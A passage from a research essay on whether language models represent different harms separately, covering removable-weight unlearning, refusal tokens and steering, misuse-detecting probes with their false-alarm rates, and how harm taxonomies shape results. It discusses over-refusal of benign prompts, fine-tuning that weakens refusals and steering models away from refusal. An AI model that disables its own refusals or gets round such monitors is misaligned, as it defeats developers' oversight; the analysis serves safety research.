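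Confinement might work less well for more entangled subjects or in much larger models. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from models trained on stories in English and Spanish. As the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, less information from unlabelled Spanish text leaked into the ordinary weights, which is encouraging. But masking reduced the models' ability in English more than filtering did, and attack and defence in cybersecurity have much more knowledge in common than two languages do. Some facts are useful both for making a virus more dangerous and for designing a vaccine. If only the reserved weights contain such a fact, removing them makes the model less useful for vaccine research, and if the ordinary weights contain it too, the model still has it after the removal.

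*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks called experts. The method moves hazardous knowledge into designated experts that engineers can later remove. Training on general text blocks those experts, so the others learn to work without them. Training on hazardous text can change only the designated experts and the routers, which choose the experts. The attention weights and the experts that every token passes through stay frozen during this process, so hazardous knowledge stored there could survive the removal.

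The WMDP paper proposes that companies offer the public a model that has unlearned hazardous knowledge and give approved users the original. If that knowledge is confined to removable weights, both versions could come from the same training run. This would let verified defenders keep the knowledge they need, but it would not separate attack from defence inside the model.

### Training refusals to be separate

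Developers can also try to create separate representations for different kinds of refusal. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) trained models to mark their refusals with special tokens for different categories. At run time, developers can suppress a category's token or set a probability threshold it must pass before the model refuses. Suppressing the tokens for particular categories gave control over those kinds of refusal.

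Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, found the separable directions mentioned earlier, for categories such as violence, illegal activity and self-harm, in a version of Llama 3 8B trained this way. They then used a probe to choose, for each prompt, whether to steer the model towards refusal or away from it. This reduced refusals of benign prompts and increased refusals of harmful ones across several benchmarks.

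Alagharu and colleagues combined the category directions into a single learned intervention, which also improved both kinds of refusal and worked in other variants of the same model without further training. Because this combined intervention succeeded, the benchmark results alone don't show that the categories are independent. A stricter test would be to steer the model away from refusal in one category and check whether refusal rates in the others stay the same.

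Even a completely successful intervention would separate only the model's decisions to refuse different kinds of harmful requests. The model would still have whatever shared mechanism it uses to write harmful answers, and it would still use the same knowledge for harmful and harmless requests.

A more ambitious idea is to assign each concept a fixed direction before training begins. One could add a penalty to the usual training loss,

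L = L_prediction + λ Σ (1 − cos(x, uₖ))

where the sum covers labelled examples of each concept k, x is the model's activation and uₖ is the direction chosen for that concept. The penalty is zero when the activations point exactly the right way. Experiments with this approach have started with very simple problems, such as representing colours, where researchers know what the correct arrangement looks like.

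Such a penalty would make a concept easier to find but would not make it removable. Training could produce a clear malware signal along the chosen direction while the knowledge needed to write malware remained stored elsewhere in the model. Selective gradient masking addresses this problem more directly, because it trains the rest of the model to work while the reserved weights are switched off.

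### Monitoring without changing the model

A monitor that flags suspected misuse does not change the model's abilities. It requires only that the harms be decodable, which is the weakest of the four senses of "separate". A company can set a strict threshold for biological misuse and a lenient one for cyber misuse, provided each monitor responds to its own category and not to harm in general. Google's probes for detecting cyber misuse in Gemini show that such monitoring is practical at scale.

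A monitor's side effects are false alarms, which mainly affect people with legitimate requests about the subject it monitors. Suppose one in 1,000 security requests is malicious, and a monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of legitimate requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 90 malicious and 999 legitimate ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. In Schwarz's experiments, better probes still flagged at least 13% of legitimate requests on the same topics as harmful ones. At that rate, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be correct.

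The side effects of monitoring depend on what an alarm triggers. If every alarm blocks the answer, the monitor could make a model less useful to defenders than unlearning would. If an alarm only starts a more thorough check, the side effects are mostly extra computation and delay. Unlike filtering, monitoring also covers cases where a user supplies the hazardous information in the prompt.

### What each kind of entanglement predicts

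The side effects should follow different patterns depending on what a harm shares with everything else:

| What is shared | Effect on other harms | Effect on benign abilities | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last steps towards refusal | Refusals change for all of them | Mainly more or less over-refusal | Training on correct refusals in other categories |
| A mechanism for writing harmful answers | The model gets worse at all of them | Losses near subjects it often refuses | Protecting the weights that other harms need |
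| Knowledge | Little change, except for related harms | Largest losses in the nearest subjects | Giving approved users a fuller model |
| Only storage space | Small, scattered changes | Small, scattered losses | More capacity or explicit protection |

Refusal is the clearest case of the first pattern. Training Mistral to answer one broad category of harmful requests weakened its refusals in other categories, but adding examples of refusals to the training data largely prevented this, so the entanglement can change.

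The pruning experiments by Orgad and colleagues fit the second pattern. Pruning weights selected for one harm also affected the others. The loss of ability was small, and the main exception was financial advice, a subject close to requests that models learn to refuse.

If hazardous and harmless tasks rely on shared knowledge, an intervention against a harm should reduce performance most on closely related tasks. The WMDP results fit this pattern, with performance falling far more on computer security than on college computer science. In the extreme case, a hazardous task and a harmless one need exactly the same fact, so no edit can remove it for one and keep it for the other. The theorem by Yang and colleagues comes close to describing this case, but it does not hold for harm in general.

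Shared storage is harder to identify because its side effects should look almost random. Larger models have more room to keep unrelated concepts apart, which could explain why leakage fell as Shilov and colleagues' models grew. But larger models may also learn to use the reserved weights better for some other reason.

Researchers could distinguish these patterns with a single experiment. They would apply an edit aimed only at malware, then measure how often the model refuses hate speech, how well it writes hate speech with refusal disabled, and how well it performs in computer security and in unrelated subjects. A change in refusal alone would suggest that the two harms share the last steps leading to refusal. If the model became worse at writing hate speech, that would suggest it uses a common mechanism to produce both. If the losses were confined to computer security, the cause would be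 knowledge that malware shares with legitimate security work, and better edits would probably help less than better control over who can use that knowledge.

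## What the evidence means for lists of harm categories

Researchers need a definition of malware to look for a malware direction or to make an edit aimed only at malware. They usually take their definitions from an existing list of harm categories, called a harm taxonomy.

Companies use these lists to state what customers may not do with a model, and standards bodies use them to give industry and regulators a common vocabulary. Testers use them to check that a benchmark covers the main harms. Annotators use them to label text consistently, and engineers use the labels to train classifiers and to tell users why a system blocked a request. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) reports that almost all the taxonomies it reviewed drew on practitioners' experience, earlier research and exploratory attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Their creators defined the categories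 first and then looked for prompts to match. None of the lists used in the experiments on harm directions came from looking inside a model.

### Where the lists came from

Shah et al. and Park et al. both used the categories of CategoricalHarmfulQA (CatQA). *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) also used harms from CatQA, and others from BeaverTails. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria built CatQA in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) from a combined list of uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibited. They divided each of its 11 categories into five subcategories and wrote ten questions for each subcategory, with help from a model that had no safety training.

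The combined list came from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), and it could easily have been different. OpenAI's policy at the time restricted tailored legal advice, medical advice and high-risk government decisions, but the researchers left these out because OpenAI's models did not refuse such requests. They kept tailored financial advice, and they kept political campaigning although they found no matching rule for it in Meta's policy.

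Other lists have similar origins. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to combine four companies' policies into a summary that guided the choice of harmful requests. Mazeika and colleagues note that the seven categories roughly match concerns raised by regulators and in prominent lawsuits, which may explain why copyright is one of them. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) based its 14 categories on earlier research. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) took 12 core categories from existing moderation systems and added nine more from annotators' notes on content that fit none of the 12. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) merged several safety standards and company policies. One of those standards was the *AILuminate* benchmark (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, developed it through an open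 working group as a step towards an international standard.

| List | Categories | Self-harm | Fraud and cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 11, each with 5 subcategories | One of five parts of physical harm | Separate categories for fraud, economic harm and malware; cybercrime under illegal activity |
| HarmBench | 7 | Encouraging it under harassment; assisting suicide under illegal activities | Fraud under illegal activities; hacking and malware in a cybercrime category |
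| BeaverTails | 14 | Own category | A category for financial crime but none for cyber misuse |
| Aegis 2.0 | 12 core and 9 finer | Own category | Separate finer categories for fraud and malware |
| HarmProfile | 15, with 57 subcategories | Own category, but mishandling a crisis under high-stakes advice | Separate categories |
| AILuminate | 12 | Own category | Both under nonviolent crimes |

### How classifying self-harm differently changes the result

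A category's direction is the average of its subcategories' directions, weighted by how many prompts each contributes. The category a list puts self-harm in therefore affects what a study can learn about it.

Suppose each subcategory has a part shared by all harms and a specific part, and the specific parts are equally long and at right angles to one another. In a category with n subcategories of equal size, the cosine between the category's specific part and that of any one subcategory is 1/√n. CatQA's physical harm category has five subcategories, so the cosine for self-harm is 1/√5, or about 0.45. The category's direction would mostly represent assault, weapons and dangerous materials.

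In HarmBench, harassment covers three types of behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, and illegal activities cover seven, including assisting suicide. If these two types have the same specific part, and every type has equally many prompts, the specific parts of the two categories have a cosine of 1/√21, or about 0.22. Moving both types into a category of their own would reduce the cosine to zero without changing the model.

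Duplication can have a much larger effect. CatQA's economic harm category includes financial fraud, employment scams and investment scams, while its fraud category includes scamming, phishing and identity theft. If all six had the same specific part and the other four subcategories each had their own, the cosine between the two categories would be

0.6² / (0.6² + 2 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.82

A researcher might then conclude that the model barely distinguishes economic harm from fraud, when it is the list that barely distinguishes them.

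Shah and colleagues found almost the same direction for employment scams and racial hate. Duplication can't explain this, but the shared phrasing discussed earlier might, since all 55 sample questions that Bhardwaj and colleagues published begin with "How can I".

The experiments with CatQA's 11 broad categories show very little about self-harm. Park and colleagues used 100 prompt pairs to find their physical harm direction, and only 20 of them concern self-harm. Their published example is a request for a caption that romanticises self-harm, and CatQA's sample question also concerns someone who wants to spread such content. Neither resembles a message from a person in danger. Ma and colleagues separate the two situations by putting encouragement of suicide under self-harm and poor handling of a crisis under high-stakes advice. Howard and colleagues could test whether a model distinguishes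 self-harm from other harms only because Aegis 2.0 has a separate label for it.

Some lists make this even harder. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) compared an early version of the MLCommons taxonomy with 17 others and found that some covered suicide and self-harm only through labels such as "Mental health issues" or "General harm".

### When a category is a rule and not a harm

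Tailored financial advice and political campaigning are ordinary activities that a company may choose not to support. AILuminate accepts financial advice if the answer includes a disclaimer, and organisations using the standard can leave out the whole category where it isn't relevant. A direction computed from prompts can't represent whether the answer will contain a disclaimer. The weak residuals for these two categories may therefore reflect how the list defines harm more than how models represent it.

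The two categories also affect results for the others. If a general harm direction is computed from equal numbers of prompts from each of CatQA's 11 categories, these two supply about 18% of the prompts.

A category's name may not describe its prompts well. The political campaigning example from Park and colleagues is an advertisement that impersonates a candidate to mislead voters, which is closer to fraud than to campaigning. Several of CatQA's sample questions on adult content describe sex crimes, including one against children. A probe trained on such questions may detect sexual violence even though its label refers to pornography.

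### Arguments for using internal evidence

A taxonomy determines how closely developers examine each harm, and evidence from inside models could show which harms need a closer look. AILuminate's official test has 1,000 prompts for each hazard, so defamation gets as many as all nonviolent crimes, which include fraud, theft, drug crime, illegal weapons, hacking and crimes such as labour trafficking. If a model handles hacking and fraud through different mechanisms, a good average score for the category could hide a serious weakness in one of them. Training Mistral to answer cybersecurity requests, for instance, left most of its other refusals in place. Where two harms share a mechanism, developers could learn more about one from results for the other, and could test the pair with fewer prompts.

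Finer categories can also improve classifiers. In Aegis 2.0, a safety classifier distinguished safe from unsafe text better when its instructions listed the nine finer categories as well as the core ones. The researchers attribute this to test data that included phishing, malware and unauthorised advice, which the core list did not cover. An improvement from filling such gaps doesn't show that the new categories matched anything inside the model.

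Deriving harm categories from data might make them less arbitrary. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grouped prompts from five benchmarks by meaning and found six main kinds of harm. They describe one of the benchmarks, WildGuardMix, as emphasising self-harm. The Aegis 2.0 researchers, using a different topic analysis, concluded that WildGuardMix represents suicide and self-harm poorly. Both could be true if the other four benchmarks contain even less, but the disagreement shows how much such results depend on the method and on what a benchmark is compared with. Categories found by clustering a model's activations would probably depend on these choices too.

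### Arguments against

The most basic objection is that most internal evidence already depends on a taxonomy. Researchers compute a direction for fraud from prompts labelled as fraud, so the direction isn't independent evidence that fraud is a natural category. Sparse autoencoders avoid this in principle, but someone still has to name their features.

Models also differ from one another. When Mazeika and colleagues attacked a range of models, Llama 2 and the GPT models failed most often on misinformation, while Baichuan 2 and Starling failed most often on chemical and biological weapons or drugs. Ma and colleagues found similar variation in 23 newer models. On a scale from 0 to 1, GLM-5.1's harmful text scored 0.91 for financial scams but 0.47 for dehumanising content. Their main comparison used only one subcategory from each category, so the financial scam score may not represent fraud as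 a whole. These are differences in behaviour, but the effects of Park and colleagues' residuals on refusal also varied between models. A taxonomy based on one model's activations might therefore suit another model badly.

Training changes the structure too. In OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning moved privacy and hate speech closer to general harm. A taxonomy that followed such changes would need revision with each new model, and developers could no longer compare scores over time.

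Even a stable internal structure might be the wrong basis for a taxonomy, because the categories have to reflect who gets hurt, what the law prohibits and how severe the damage could be. Hate speech and help with crimes have nearly the same direction in Gemma, but they have different victims and fall under different laws. AILuminate separates child sexual exploitation from other sex crimes and from sexual content, with good reason even if a model represented all three alike. Nothing in a model's activations could justify the 25-year cut-off in its definition of defamation, which treats a false and damaging claim as unacceptable if the person is alive but acceptable if they died at least 25 years ago.

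A taxonomy based on a model's internal structure could also copy the model's mistakes. If a model can't distinguish a person seeking support from one seeking a means of self-harm, merging the two categories would hide a failure that tests should reveal. I think these objections rule out internal structure as the basis of a taxonomy, but it is still useful for deciding where to add tests, probes or training data within one.

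### Why one request may need several labels

A request for an email that will trick employees into revealing their passwords is both fraud, because the email deceives its recipients, and cyber misuse, because the passwords give access to a computer system. In CatQA and HarmProfile, phishing is a kind of fraud. But when Ma and colleagues sorted the malware-related text in their collection by theme, about one sixth fell into a group that GPT-5.5 labelled credential theft and phishing automation.

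If each request gets only one harm label, a probe can miss requests that belong to two categories. Suppose a model represents fraud and cyber misuse as two coordinates, with ordinary fraud at (1, 0), malware at (0, 1) and phishing at (1, 1), all equally common. If phishing is labelled only as fraud, the average cyber request minus the average of the rest is (−1, ½). A probe that uses this difference as its direction gives malware a score of ½, phishing −½ and ordinary fraud −1, so a cyber monitor with a cut-off at zero would miss phishing. If phishing has both labels, the direction becomes (−½, 1), and the scores are 1 for malware, ½ for phishing and −½ for ordinary fraud. The monitor now catches both malware and phishing, although only the labels have changed and the model's activations are the same.

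People who label data have found it hard to keep categories mutually exclusive. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses 19 categories and reports a trade-off between making them detailed and keeping them distinct. It lets a question-and-answer pair belong to several categories, and the labels for discrimination and hate speech had a correlation of 0.408. Violence also often occurred together with "non-violent unethical behavior", because the violence category included incitement and help with crimes.

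Multiple labels require annotators to make more decisions, and annotators may disagree more often. AILuminate avoids this problem when scoring answers, because annotators only have to decide whether an answer is unacceptable under any category. That is enough for a safety grade, but researchers studying whether harms are separate need to know which prompts belong to several categories. They can then leave those prompts out when testing transfer from one harm to another, as Orgad and colleagues did.

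### What to do in practice

The best-supported recommendation is to label prompts as finely as possible and combine the labels afterwards. Researchers could then compute directions under several taxonomies and check whether their conclusions hold. Park and colleagues list their reliance on a single taxonomy as a limitation, and regrouping existing prompts would address it with little effort. *DANGERLENS* (2026) regroups the categories of existing benchmarks by mechanism or by whom they protect, which separates self-harm from injury to others. However, it assigns each prompt to a new group based on the prompt's original category, so it can't recover distinctions missing from the original list.

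Labeling each request by task would also help, because emergent misalignment spread more easily to new topics than to new tasks. HarmBench already has a second set of categories for the form of a request, such as whether it includes a document or an image. A similar set could record whether the user wants instructions, code, a story or a summary.

After any intervention aimed at one harm, developers should also retest categories that the taxonomy treats as unrelated, because the intervention often affects those too.

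The evidence doesn't support merging two harm categories, or dropping the tests for one, just because their directions have a high cosine similarity. That similarity depends on the harmless prompts used as a baseline, the token where the directions are measured, and which categories are on the list. Safeguards against two harms with similar directions can also fail under different attacks. For severe harms such as biological weapons or child sexual exploitation, the extra work of separate tests is small compared with the damage a missed failure could do.
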